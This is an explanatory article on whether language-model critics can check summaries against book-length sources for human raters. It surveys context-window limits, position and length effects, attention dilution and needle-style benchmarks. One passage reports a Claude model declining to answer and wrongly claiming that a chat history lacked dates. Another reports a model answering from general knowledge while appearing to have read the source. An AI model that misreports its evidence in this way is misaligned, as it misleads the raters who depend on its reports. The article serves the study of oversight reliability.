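# Can language models check claims against book-length sources? Long-context reliability and AI critics

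## What a source-checking critic does and why the length of the source matters

A source-checking critic is a language model that compares a text with its source and reports any errors it finds to a human evaluator, called the rater. The source may be a novel, an annual report or a file of court documents. Raters want this help mostly because reading the source takes so long. For example, a rater might have one afternoon to judge a summary of a 130,000-token novel they have never opened. The summary makes 20 claims about matters such as who inherits the house and why the sisters quarrel. The critic, which has the full text, flags three of the claims, with a reason and a page number for each, and raises nothing against the other 17.

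Suppose that three of the twenty claims are false and that the critic caught two of them. Its third flag is a false alarm, a true claim reported as an error. The rater can check all three flags in a few minutes by turning to the three pages. The missed error is harder to find because it is among the seventeen claims that look fine, some of which can only be checked by reading the novel. A critic that judges 95% of claims correctly makes one mistake per 20-claim summary on average. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all twenty claims right only about 36% of the time, compared with about 82% for a critic that is 99% accurate.

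Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, gives the rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word, so the novel in the example has about 97,500 words. The ratio varies by model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the reference page for a model of September 2026, a million tokens is about 750,000 words on the company's older models and about 555,000 on its current ones. The same novel would be roughly 175,000 tokens on the current models.

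Gartenberg's *What is a long context window?*, published when Google released Gemini 1.5 in 2024, explains that the context window is the largest total number of tokens a model accepts at once. Many models can now fit a whole novel. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, enough for seven such novels, and Google's *Long context* puts many Gemini models at a million tokens or more. But the window only limits how much text goes in, so the more useful figure is the effective context length, the input length up to which a model still meets a stated performance standard. This length depends on the standard. The same model could have a long effective length for finding a name and a much shorter one for following a character's motives.

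The critic's task is claim verification, which means deciding whether a statement is true or false according to a given source, even when the source differs from the facts. If a historical novel moves a battle by a year, a summary of the novel that gives the real date is wrong.

### The bottleneck argument

The worry about critics and long sources comes down to four premises.

1. The rater cannot check the source unaided.
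2. The rater's judgment therefore depends on the critic's report.
3. The critic's own reading of the source limits how good that report can be.
4. That reading gets worse as the source grows or as the evidence lies further apart.

If all four claims hold, the critic helps least where the rater most needs help. The claims rest on quite different kinds of evidence, some of which will go out of date sooner than the rest.

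Whether a rater can check a source unaided depends on how long it takes to read. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, reported that their paid evaluators needed over 12 hours on average to read a full book, and more than another hour to write a summary of it. New models do not change how long a person takes to read a book. Raters can check some claims unaided by searching the file for a name or opening a cited page, but searching is not enough to check twenty claims about a plot.

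Experiments with raters bear on how much they depend on the critic. The case for using critics assumes that judging their help is easier than judging the original work, as *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) states openly. The paper's example is computer code, where confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. In the case of the novel, the assumption holds for a flag with a page number, but not for the seventeen claims the critic didn't flag or for a flag whose only reason is that nothing in the book supports the claim. The rater has to take the critic's word on those.

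To measure how much a critic's reading of the source limits its report, researchers give a model statements about a source that they already know to be true or false, and count the correct labels. Several results in later sections use pair accuracy, the share of true/false claim pairs in which a model labels both claims correctly. Random guessing gives 25%. A more direct method is to withhold part of the source. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared two small verification models on documents averaging 17,500 tokens, with errors deliberately introduced into half of the answers. The verifier that could read the full document caught 55% of the unsupported material. The one that stopped at 8,000 tokens, and so could not check claims against the rest of the document, caught 6%. Both are lightweight classifiers, far weaker than a leading language model, and even the better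 one missed almost half of the unsupported material.

A model's report on a book isn't always as good as its reading of the book. The report can be better, because the model may have seen the book in training. Wu and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3 questions about well-known books and films without giving it any text or summary, and it beat or nearly matched the best published systems on every measure. A rater working with an unpublished manuscript or a private case file doesn't get this benefit. The report can also be worse than the reading. The models that Saunders and colleagues trained were better at recognizing that an answer had a flaw than at describing the flaw, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap closed in larger models.

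Testing the remaining premise, about length and spread, requires experiments that keep the task the same and change the amount of text or the location of the evidence. The simplest is the needle test, in which a fact is planted in a long text and the model has to retrieve it. Chroma's *Context Rot* reported that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a search database, which is more appealing if models handle long inputs badly, so results from other groups are needed too, and there are many.

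The premises about how well the critic reads are the part of the argument most likely to go out of date, because they describe particular models. A 2026 model may not have the failures found in a 2023 model. If longer sources stopped making critics less reliable, the rater would still depend on the critic just as much, but a source's length would no longer be a special reason to distrust the critic.

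### How much of the source a claim needs

A reader can settle many claims about a long book with only a small part of it. A claim's evidence scope is how much of the source a reader needs to settle it. Suppose the novel follows a woman called Nora, who receives an unsigned letter in the opening chapter.

The claim "Nora is nineteen when the letter arrives" can be checked against one sentence, without the other 97,000 words of the book. Checking "Nora turns down the post in Lisbon because her father is ill, whatever she tells her employer" takes a whole passage, because no single line gives the reason but the full scene does. Checking "Nora's trust in her sister wears away over the course of the book" takes the whole source, and researchers call this a global claim. Its evidence is spread across small moments, such as a cooler greeting or an unanswered question, none of which proves the claim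 on its own.

Global claims, which can only be checked against the whole book, are common when readers choose what to write about. In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), annotators sorted a sample of claim pairs written by readers of novels. Checking required the whole book for 47.9% of the pairs, a single passage for 39.7%, and a sentence or two for 12.4%.

Scope is separate from evidence dispersion, which is how widely the needed evidence is spread through the source. Checking "The man who mends the boat in chapter 2 is the witness at the trial in chapter 31" may require only two sentences, but they are hundreds of pages apart. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, using the Wikipedia article on New York City as an example. Finding the city's population requires one easily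 found snippet. Counting the syllables in the article requires all of the text but no searching. Asking whether the mayor took office before or after Hurricane Sandy requires two snippets from different places, and asking what makes the city prominent in the world is hard in both scope and dispersion. Their notion of dispersion is somewhat broader than distance, because it also treats evidence as harder to find when the wording is obscure or the text gives the fact only once. They concluded that most tests of the time were demanding in scope or dispersion, but seldom both. Checking a global claim about a novel is demanding in both, so a good score on a needle test is weak evidence that a model can do it.

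A single passage can refute a claim of absence, such as "she never learns who wrote the letter", by showing her finding out. Confirming the claim requires reading the entire text, because that scene could be on any unread page. The opposite claim, that she does learn who wrote it, takes only one passage to confirm but the whole book to refute.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition under which not finding something justifies the answer "no". The evidence must be complete for the scope it describes, S(E), and that scope must include the whole scope of the question, S(q) (formally, S(q) ⊆ S(E)). Otherwise the right answer is "unknown". Its examples include the question of whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. A full index of the conference can justify a "no", but twenty search results or a full index of the main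 track alone cannot, even if all three lists show the same titles.

The test used 2,500 matched pairs with the same question and visible facts, differing only in whether the record was complete. Across three model families, models often treated a partial record as complete, especially when the text only implied that it was partial. Changing the prompt did not consistently fix this. It tended to reduce wrong "no" answers but increase wrong "unknown" answers when the record was complete.

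Most of the time, a critic catches an invention by noticing that the source never mentions it. Suppose the summary says Nora fights a duel, and the novel contains no duel. Unless some passage contradicts the claim, the critic can flag it only because the duel appears nowhere in the whole text. For this reason, the fact-checking instructions in *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that tests a language model's encyclopedic claims against outside evidence, allow three verdicts: supported, refuted and insufficient. *LLMpedia* warns that without a firm rule, a naive judge confuses evidence that does not mention something with evidence that refutes it. A critic with only part of the novel should therefore return "insufficient" for the duel. It can call the duel an error if it has the whole novel and has actually taken it all in, which a large context window does not guarantee.

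### Ways to read a long source

The verdict on the duel therefore depends on how the critic reads.

- It can take in everything at once, with the full source in its context window.
- It can work from retrieved excerpts: a search selects parts of the source, and the model receives only those.
- It can go chunk by chunk, checking each claim against one stretch of text after another and then combining the verdicts.
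- It can search as an agent, choosing its own queries and opening further pages in the light of what it has found.

Retrieval suits a one-sentence claim, but the usual five or ten excerpts can easily leave out needed evidence when the text is very long. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) found this for questions that depend on two linked facts. Chunk-by-chunk checking eventually covers every page, but Liu and colleagues warn that it fails when the evidence spans several sections, and that the verdicts on different chunks may disagree.

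### Where the worry came from

In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. They wanted human judgments to train on, but could not expect an evaluator to read a book for each one. Their paper, *Summarizing books with human feedback*, presents the work as a trial run for supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to evaluate.

GPT-3 could take only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the team cut each book into about 200 pieces of around 600 tokens. The model summarized every piece, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on up to a single summary of the book. Evaluators compared each first-level summary with its piece of the book, and each later summary only with the summaries it was based on. Each judgment therefore took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarize a full book.

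With this method, mistakes in lower-level summaries were treated as facts at higher levels. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, and the surrounding chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he was asking for her hand in marriage. An evaluator one level up, who sees only summaries, has no reason to object. Wu and colleagues also worried about evidence "sprinkled lightly" through a book, such as small signs of growing love or resentment that together form a main theme but are each too minor to make it into a chapter summary. Such a theme is a global claim in the sense used above, and it was lost before any human saw it.

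For the final test, the team paid two evaluators per book to read 40 popular books from 2020 and then rate the summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and the average was well below that of human work. The full-book summaries also scored lower than any of the separate steps, which the researchers attributed to errors accumulating from level to level. They wanted evaluators to use the lower-level summaries as an aid and check the original text when something looked odd, but this wasn't feasible, partly because the models' context windows were short.

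Critic models followed a year later, in OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which cites the book project as an earlier example of using a model to help people judge a model's work. Saunders and colleagues trained models to point out flaws in summaries, and evaluators who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. But the texts were mostly under 2,048 tokens, about a sixtieth of the length of the novel in the opening example. OpenAI called the easiness of the task an important limitation, because a person needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary without help.

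## Position and length effects: experiments and explanations

Context windows grew quickly after OpenAI's first critic models. By 2023 the company had a version of GPT-3.5 that accepted 16,000 tokens, and Anthropic had a Claude model that accepted 100,000. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether such models used all the text they accepted. They changed only the position of one relevant passage in the input and counted the correct answers.

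### The U-shaped curve of 2023

The main test used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each came with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. A search system had ranked the others as relevant, so topic alone did not identify the right one.

With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy followed a U-shaped curve: it answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. The model scored 88.3% when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given no passages. So when the answer was in the middle, the model did slightly worse than with no passages, which a rater who gives a critic the source would not expect.

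The twenty passages totaled only about 2,900 tokens, so the failure occurred within a few pages of text. It also varied a lot between models. Claude-1.3 scored 59.9%, 56.8% and 60.1% at the same three positions, well above its 48.3% without passages. A larger context window didn't help GPT-3.5, whose 16,000-token version produced almost the same curve as the standard version on inputs that fitted both.

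A second test used random strings instead of natural language. The model received up to 300 pairs of strings and had to return the string paired with a given key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, while the 16,000-token GPT-3.5 dropped to 45.6% at its worst position. Putting the key before the list as well as after it raised its score to 100%, presumably because a model that reads from left to right can then compare each pair with the key as it goes. The same change barely affected results on the Wikipedia questions. For a critic, stating the claim both before and after the source adds very little to the prompt, but it may help only with literal lookups.

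### What later models do with the middle

Later studies disagree about how position affects performance. *HELMET* (2024), a test suite with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally favored text near the end of the input, and that on long inputs they often did better with text in the middle than at the start. Chroma tried 11 positions in its 2025 needle test and saw no notable difference between them.

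For *NovelQA*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2025) collected 2,305 questions about 89 novels, mostly from students of English literature, and analyzed four models' accuracy by where the evidence lay. On average, the models got 46.8% of free-form answers right when the evidence came before the 100,000th token and 25.4% when it came later. Three of the four models showed a U-shaped pattern in novels of 65,000 to 100,000 tokens, but in longer novels accuracy tended to keep falling towards the end.

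Part of that fall occurred because the researchers cut off the end of any novel that was too long for a model's window. GPT-4's window held 128,000 tokens, so it never received much of the late evidence. It scored 32.0% on questions about late evidence, close to the 34.3% it scored across all questions without the novel. Claude 2.1 had a 200,000-token window and still fell from 62.0% to 30.6%, though some of the novels were too long for it as well. Unlike Liu and colleagues, the researchers also didn't choose where the evidence lay, so the late questions may have been harder for other reasons.

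*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from five Chinese developers, including four new flagship releases. The models had to solve a school math problem placed at the end or in the middle of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of other text. The other text was math problems with worked solutions, math problems without solutions, or ordinary prose.

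With 64,000 tokens of worked solutions as filler, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of problems placed at the end of the input and 8% of those in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, solved 100% at the end and 68% in the middle. The other three new releases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, scored within four points of their end-position results when the problem was in the middle. When the filler was unsolved problems instead, all four new models lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle. Ordinary prose filler did little harm to most of the five older models, though the smallest, Qwen 2.5-7B, lost 30 points at 64,000 tokens.

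The wrong answers help to explain this. In the older models, 76% of the errors in the middle position matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end. The models had often solved the wrong problem rather than failed to see the middle of the text. Zhang and colleagues concede that their data can't fully separate an effect of position from interference by similar material. The distinction matters for an AI critic because a novel is full of similar material. If Nora receives three letters, a critic checking a claim about the first could confuse it with either of the others.

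Each condition had only 50 problems, so the margin of error is about 14 points when accuracy is near 50%. A drop from 96% to 8% is far outside that margin, but a drop of 6 points could be chance. Most of the 64,000-token results also come from a single random draw. On a second task, multiple-choice science questions, all nine models did worse when the question was in the middle, but only one drop was statistically significant. The experiment also moved the whole problem, whereas a critic gets its claim in a fixed place and has to find the evidence elsewhere. None of the nine models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

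### Length without the change of position

A longer text usually puts the evidence further from the question, so position experiments can't isolate the effect of length. Chroma kept the question and the planted fact the same and added more text around them. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question and the fact were less similar in meaning. Adding one misleading sentence on the same topic lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. All 18 models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Chroma offers no mechanism for this, but it suggests that models may also have trouble with novels, since they are coherent text.

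In a more realistic test, Chroma asked 306 questions about long chat histories. The models saw either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model family did better with the short version. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history gave no dates for two events when it did. A critic that did this would report true claims as unsupported. However, the comparison overstates the benefit of retrieval, because the 300 tokens were chosen using human labels of what was relevant, and a search system would choose less accurately.

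Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of input length. They put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on the same problems dropped by 24.2%.

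They then replaced the essays with blank space, and accuracy still fell. Next they blocked the model's attention to everything except the evidence and the question, which were 30,000 positions apart. Llama's score on adding three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47%, and its score on math word problems fell from 86.1% to 66.5%. Finally they put the blank space first and the evidence directly before the question. Accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama and up to 17% for Mistral-7B, the other small model.

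The larger commercial models of the time differed widely. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right, and neither lost more than 7 points on any task. The Claude model in the test fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on multiple-choice questions, and half of that drop had already happened at 7,500 tokens. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. Du and colleagues conclude that the commercial models were generally more robust than the small ones, but that most of them still lost accuracy on most tasks. The copying test shows that a model could find the evidence when asked, but the model may not have done so while solving the problem.

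### Position and length in fact-checking itself

The experiments above used questions, sums and puzzles. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) varied length and position in claim verification, so it is the closest of these experiments to a critic's job.

The claims came from three public collections: 4,000 each from HOVER and FEVEROUS, and 907 from ClimateFEVER. Each claim comes with evidence sentences, mostly from Wikipedia, and a label marking it as supported or refuted by that evidence. Random guessing would be right half the time. The experiments tested five open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model).

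Each model first judged the claims with no evidence, then with only the evidence sentences. The researchers then placed the evidence, as one block, inside filler from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They tested total lengths of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, with the block at eleven positions from the start of the text to the end, for 44 combinations per model.

The first two steps provide baselines for interpreting the rest. On FEVEROUS, the models got 61% to 64% right from the claim alone and 76% to 82% with clean evidence. A model's accuracy should stay near the higher figure if it uses the evidence wherever it appears, and fall back to the lower one if it overlooks the evidence. The last two columns below give the accuracy at the worst length for each position.

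| Model | Claim only | Claim and evidence, no filler | Evidence at the start, worst length | Evidence in the middle, worst length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 82% | 69% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61% | 81% | 79% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62% | 82% | 83% | 71% |

When the evidence was in the middle of the prompt, the three small models scored below their claim-only figure, at roughly the level of a coin toss. GPT-3.5 had shown the same effect in 2023 on a task other than fact-checking, doing worse with evidence deep in irrelevant text than with no evidence. ClimateFEVER had the most extreme cases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama judged 83% of those claims correctly from the claim alone, but only 44% when the evidence was four fifths of the way through an 8,000-token prompt.

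Larger size helped, and model family also mattered. Qwen3-32B was steadier than the large Llama model despite having fewer than half as many parameters. With the evidence in the middle of 16,000 tokens, it scored 83% on FEVEROUS, as good as with no filler. Its worst FEVEROUS result, 70%, came with the evidence at the very end of a 4,000-token prompt, where the U-shaped curve predicts a good score. The curve appears in the averages but is a poor guide to how a particular model will perform.

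The effect of length was uneven too. Averaged over all positions, accuracy was typically lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000, but both Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and improved somewhat at longer lengths. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that this may be due to how the models were trained at particular lengths. If so, a critic's accuracy at one length would be a poor guide to its accuracy at another.

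The advantage of having evidence at the start of a prompt disappears quickly, which is the most worrying detail for a critic. In a 2,000-token prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70% on FEVEROUS with the evidence at the start and 59% with it a fifth of the way in, about 400 tokens later. Someone who assembles a prompt from search results can put the best passage first, but a novel's order is fixed and almost every passage is in the interior.

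The study's accuracy figures for buried evidence don't separate missed errors from false alarms, so the claim-only results allow only a guess about which is more common. Without evidence, the big Llama correctly labeled 91% of the refuted FEVEROUS claims but only 34% of the supported ones, so it rejected about two thirds of the true claims. If it has the same bias when it misses evidence in a long text, most of its mistakes will be false alarms.

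It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a 130,000-token novel. A novel is harder because it is about eight times as long as the longest prompt, its evidence isn't gathered in one hand-picked block, and it contains more passages that could be mistaken for evidence than an unrelated article about llamas does. But the tests used open models from 2024 and 2025, and the best of them got only slightly worse, so a leading model of 2026 may well do better. Length also isn't the only obstacle, since no model got past 65% on HOVER even with clean evidence and no filler.

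### How attention gets diluted

The usual explanations start from attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens. For the token it is processing, the model computes a list of numbers called a query. Each earlier token, and the current token itself, has a key and a value, which are also lists of numbers. The model scores each token's relevance by multiplying the query by that token's key, number by number, and adding up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The output is the weighted average of the values. One such computation is called a head. A layer contains many heads, and a model has dozens of layers.

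The weights always add up to one, so every extra token takes a share. Suppose the one token that carries the evidence has score s and N other tokens all score 0. Since e to the power 0 is 1, the weight on the evidence is

w = e^s / (e^s + N)

With s = 10, e^s is about 22,000. The evidence gets about 96% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, 14% among 130,000 (the length of the novel), and 2% among a million. Its share falls because there are more other tokens, though it is just as relevant.

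Solving for s gives s = ln N + ln(w/(1−w)), so the score has to grow with the natural logarithm of N to keep the same weight. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million requires raising s from 10 to about 16.9. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same requirement for a single head. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that for any fixed gap in scores, softmax weights shrink in proportion to 1/N. The second paper also proposes a replacement for softmax that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero.

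The sum is right, but a real model is a long way from one head and one useful token.

- Heads differ in what they respond to. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that for this reason no single correction for length suits all of them.
- Other tokens don't all score 0. According to *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025), the correction a model needs grows with ln N or only with its square root, depending on how those scores are distributed.
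- A rival with a high score does far more damage than a stretch of irrelevant text. In the formula, one other token with a score of 10 takes as much weight as 22,000 tokens with a score of 0. This fits the trouble that models had with similar math problems and misleading sentences.
- Models learn to park spare weight on the first few tokens, known as attention sinks, whatever those tokens mean. *FocuSFT* (2026) measured a model that gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of its context after ordinary fine-tuning, and raised this to 41.4% with a different training method.
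- Layers add their outputs together. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that an early layer's contribution therefore becomes a smaller fraction of what later layers receive, and evidence from far back usually enters early.

Dilution also has nothing to say about position. In the formula, evidence on page 1 and evidence on page 200 get the same weight.

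### Why the start and the end have an advantage

Most language models use causal masking, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The first token can therefore influence the last one both directly and through the tokens in between, and each extra layer multiplies these indirect routes. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

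Masking explains a preference for the start but not for the end. The preference for the end comes from the residual connection, which carries each token's own representation forward and adds it to the output of every layer. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, showed that masking and the residual connection together produce a U-shaped pattern of influence before any training. A two-layer network with a three-token text illustrates this, assuming that an untrained model spreads its attention evenly over the tokens the mask allows. With masking alone, the first, second and third tokens have 61%, 28% and 11% of the influence on the final output. If each layer instead takes half of its result from attention and half from the residual connection, the figures become 32%, 24% and 44%, with the low point in the middle.

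Chowdhury found the same shape in a real 24-layer network, both before and after training. He measured how strongly each position affects the output, which he notes is different from how often the model finds a fact there.

The third ingredient is position encoding. Attention scores alone do not depend on word order, so models need to encode position. A common method, RoPE, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the score changes with the distance between two tokens. Wu and colleagues showed that this tends to lower the scores of distant tokens, which favors recent text within each layer, while masking increasingly favors the start as layers accumulate. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combine all three ingredients and get broad profiles of influence that are often, but not always,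 U-shaped.

Architecture alone can't explain the position effects. Liu and colleagues found that the smallest Llama-2 model favored only the end of its input, while larger models with the same design showed the full U-shaped pattern. They also tested Flan-UL2. On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the length used in its training, its scores at the best and worst positions differed by only 1.9 points. The dip in the middle appeared on longer inputs, and causal masking can't have caused it because Flan-UL2 doesn't apply a causal mask to its input.

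Those results suggest that training is a cause. Training data contains few very long texts, and presumably fewer still in which one passage depends on another 100,000 tokens away, so models get little practice at using evidence over such distances. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains the decline past 100,000 tokens in NovelQA, but they did not test it. This explanation also fits the differences between models with similar architectures better than the others do, and it is the easiest for developers to address.

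### Which explanations have passed a test

Low attention on a passage and a wrong answer about it may occur together without one causing the other. Changing one thing inside a model and measuring its accuracy again gives stronger evidence of causation.

Dilution has had the most direct test of this kind. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pick out the one document that answers a query. It was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents, but 0.2% of the time with 10,000 (about a million tokens). At the layer where the model selects its answer, the share of the attention output that came from the right document fell from 91% to 1%. The researchers then multiplied the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, roughly as in the formula above, and accuracy at the largest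 size rose to 16.5%. Passing only a shortlist of 256 documents to the later layers raised it to 18.8%.

So dilution was a cause in that model, though probably not the only one, since even with the rescaling the right document received only about 2% of the attention. The task also became harder. An ordinary search system, which scores each document separately and so can't suffer from dilution, fell from 95.5% to 20.2% on the same collections. Gollapudi and colleagues report a similar fall for Google's Gemini-3-flash, from 95.0% to 16.2%, and take it as a sign that the problem is general. But most of that fall could come from the larger number of near misses, and nobody outside Google can inspect the model's attention to find out.

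The blocked-filler experiment by Du and colleagues counts against dilution as a complete explanation. Blocking the filler left the model sharing its attention among the same tokens as in the short prompt, but accuracy still fell. The evidence was now farther from the question, which points to position encoding and lack of training at long range. However, accuracy also fell in the version with the evidence right next to the question, where the distance was the same as in the short prompt, so at least two things seem to go wrong in these small models as the input grows.

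Chowdhury describes a 2024 experiment on position bias in which Hsieh and colleagues corrected for the part of a model's attention that depended only on position. The model then used the middle of its input much better. Wu and colleagues trained tiny networks on sequences of eight items and found that the U-shaped bias appeared when the training answers were always first or last, but not when they were spread evenly. This supports the explanation that the bias comes from training, though a result from eight-item sequences may not hold for books.

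One remedy helps even though the cause is unsettled. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant evidence, then gave it the problem again with only the copied text. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, Mistral-7B's accuracy on math problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o, which had lost less accuracy, improved by at most about 4 points on two tasks from RULER, a synthetic test suite. A critic could use this method to check claims about Nora's age or her reasons for turning down the post in Lisbon, if it finds the right passage. But to check the claim that her trust in her sister wears away over the book, it would have to copy out much of the novel.

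## Needle tests and the harder synthetic suites

A critic can only quote evidence it has found. Researchers mostly use synthetic tests to measure whether models can find information. A script assembles the text, so the right answer is known in advance. These tests are easy to make at any length, and a model can't pass them by remembering a famous book. Researchers have made them much harder since 2023 because models kept passing the early ones.

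### One odd sentence among the essays

In 2023 the developer Greg Kamradt inserted an unrelated sentence, the "needle", into a "haystack" of essays by Paul Graham, who writes mostly about startups. The sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. Kamradt then asked a model, "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" He varied the amount of text and how far into it the sentence appeared, which gave a grid of scores.

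Near-perfect scores on the basic needle test soon became normal. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found them among the 17 models it examined. As Chroma notes, people often took such scores to mean that a model handles long texts equally well whatever the task.

The test is easy partly because nine of the question's ten words also occur in the needle. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap at 0.905 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shared words give the needle much higher attention scores than the rest of the text, which protects it from dilution.

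The needle also stands out because nothing else in the essays recommends eating a sandwich in a park, so the model has little to confuse it with. Hsieh and colleagues removed this advantage by building the whole haystack from needles of the same form. At 256,000 tokens, the score of Yi-34B, an open model, dropped by about 40 points, and the model often returned a value located near the correct one in the text.

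Finally, the needle is one sentence long, but most claims that readers write about novels need more than one sentence of evidence. Kamradt's test is most like checking a claim such as "Nora is nineteen when the letter arrives", and even then a novel may mention many ages and letters.

### RULER's thirteen tasks

Hsieh and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, built RULER to test more than simple lookup. It has 13 tasks in four groups:

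- **Retrieval, eight tasks.** A sentence in the essays gives the "special magic number" for some word, and the model has to return the number. Harder versions add decoy needles, give one word several numbers, or put several questions at once.
- **Multi-hop tracing, one task.** The text sets X1 to 12345, much later sets X2 equal to X1, and later still sets X3 equal to X2. The model has to list every variable with the value 12345.
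- **Aggregation, two tasks.** The model reads a very long list of words and returns the most common ones.
- **Question answering, two tasks.** The model answers an ordinary reading-comprehension question after the script has mixed the relevant paragraph with many unrelated ones.

Tracing tasks are a proxy for recognizing one character under several names, such as "Nora", "Miss Hale" and "the new clerk". Aggregation tasks are a proxy for summarizing, where the answer depends on material throughout the text.

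Each model answered 500 questions per task at each of six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. To pass at a given length, a model had to average more than 85.6%, the score of the small model Llama2-7B at 4,000 tokens. The effective length in the table is the longest length at which a model passed, and the last three columns give average scores.

| Model | Claimed window | Effective length | At 4,000 tokens | At 32,000 | At 128,000 |
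|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | over 128,000 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.6% | 93.2% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.5% | 94.8% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2 72B | 128,000 | 32,000 | 96.9% | 94.1% | 53.7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 16,000 | 93.6% | 75.4% | 13.8% |
| LWM 7B | 1 million | under 4,000 | 82.3% | 69.1% | 65.0% |

All 17 models claimed windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but in the 2024 results only ten passed at that length, and only Gemini passed at 128,000. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, October 2026) tested leading commercial models on a mix of lookup tasks from RULER and HELMET at 512,000 tokens, and they scored close to the maximum.

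RULER's pass mark of 85.6% is low for a critic. A critic that judged claims with that accuracy would misjudge about three in a 20-claim summary. The average score also depends heavily on lookup tasks. A model could score zero on tracing and aggregation and still reach 77% if it did everything else perfectly.

The individual errors are more informative than the averages. On one of the word-counting tasks at 128,000 tokens, over 80% of Yi-34B's output was copied from the worked example at the start of the prompt. On the question-answering tasks, the model's score fell towards its score without any documents, and some of its wrong answers were the same in both cases. A critic that did this would be judging the novel from general knowledge while appearing to have read it.

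Hsieh and colleagues say they could not check whether their tasks predict performance on realistic ones. They recommend RULER as a convenient check but prefer tests such as the claim pairs about novels. Some models with good RULER scores do badly on those pairs.

### Questions that share no words with the answer

NoLiMa keeps the form of the needle test but removes nearly all the word overlap between question and needle, which falls from 0.905 to 0.069. In one example, the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version of the question names the state of Saxony instead, so the model also has to know that Dresden is in Saxony.

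The haystacks consist of short snippets from ten books, in random order. Modarressi and colleagues removed any text that could suggest a different answer and ran 7,540 tests at each length. They compared each model's scores on longer inputs with its own score on inputs of up to 1,000 tokens, so that missing knowledge, such as where an opera house is, would not be mistaken for difficulty with long texts.

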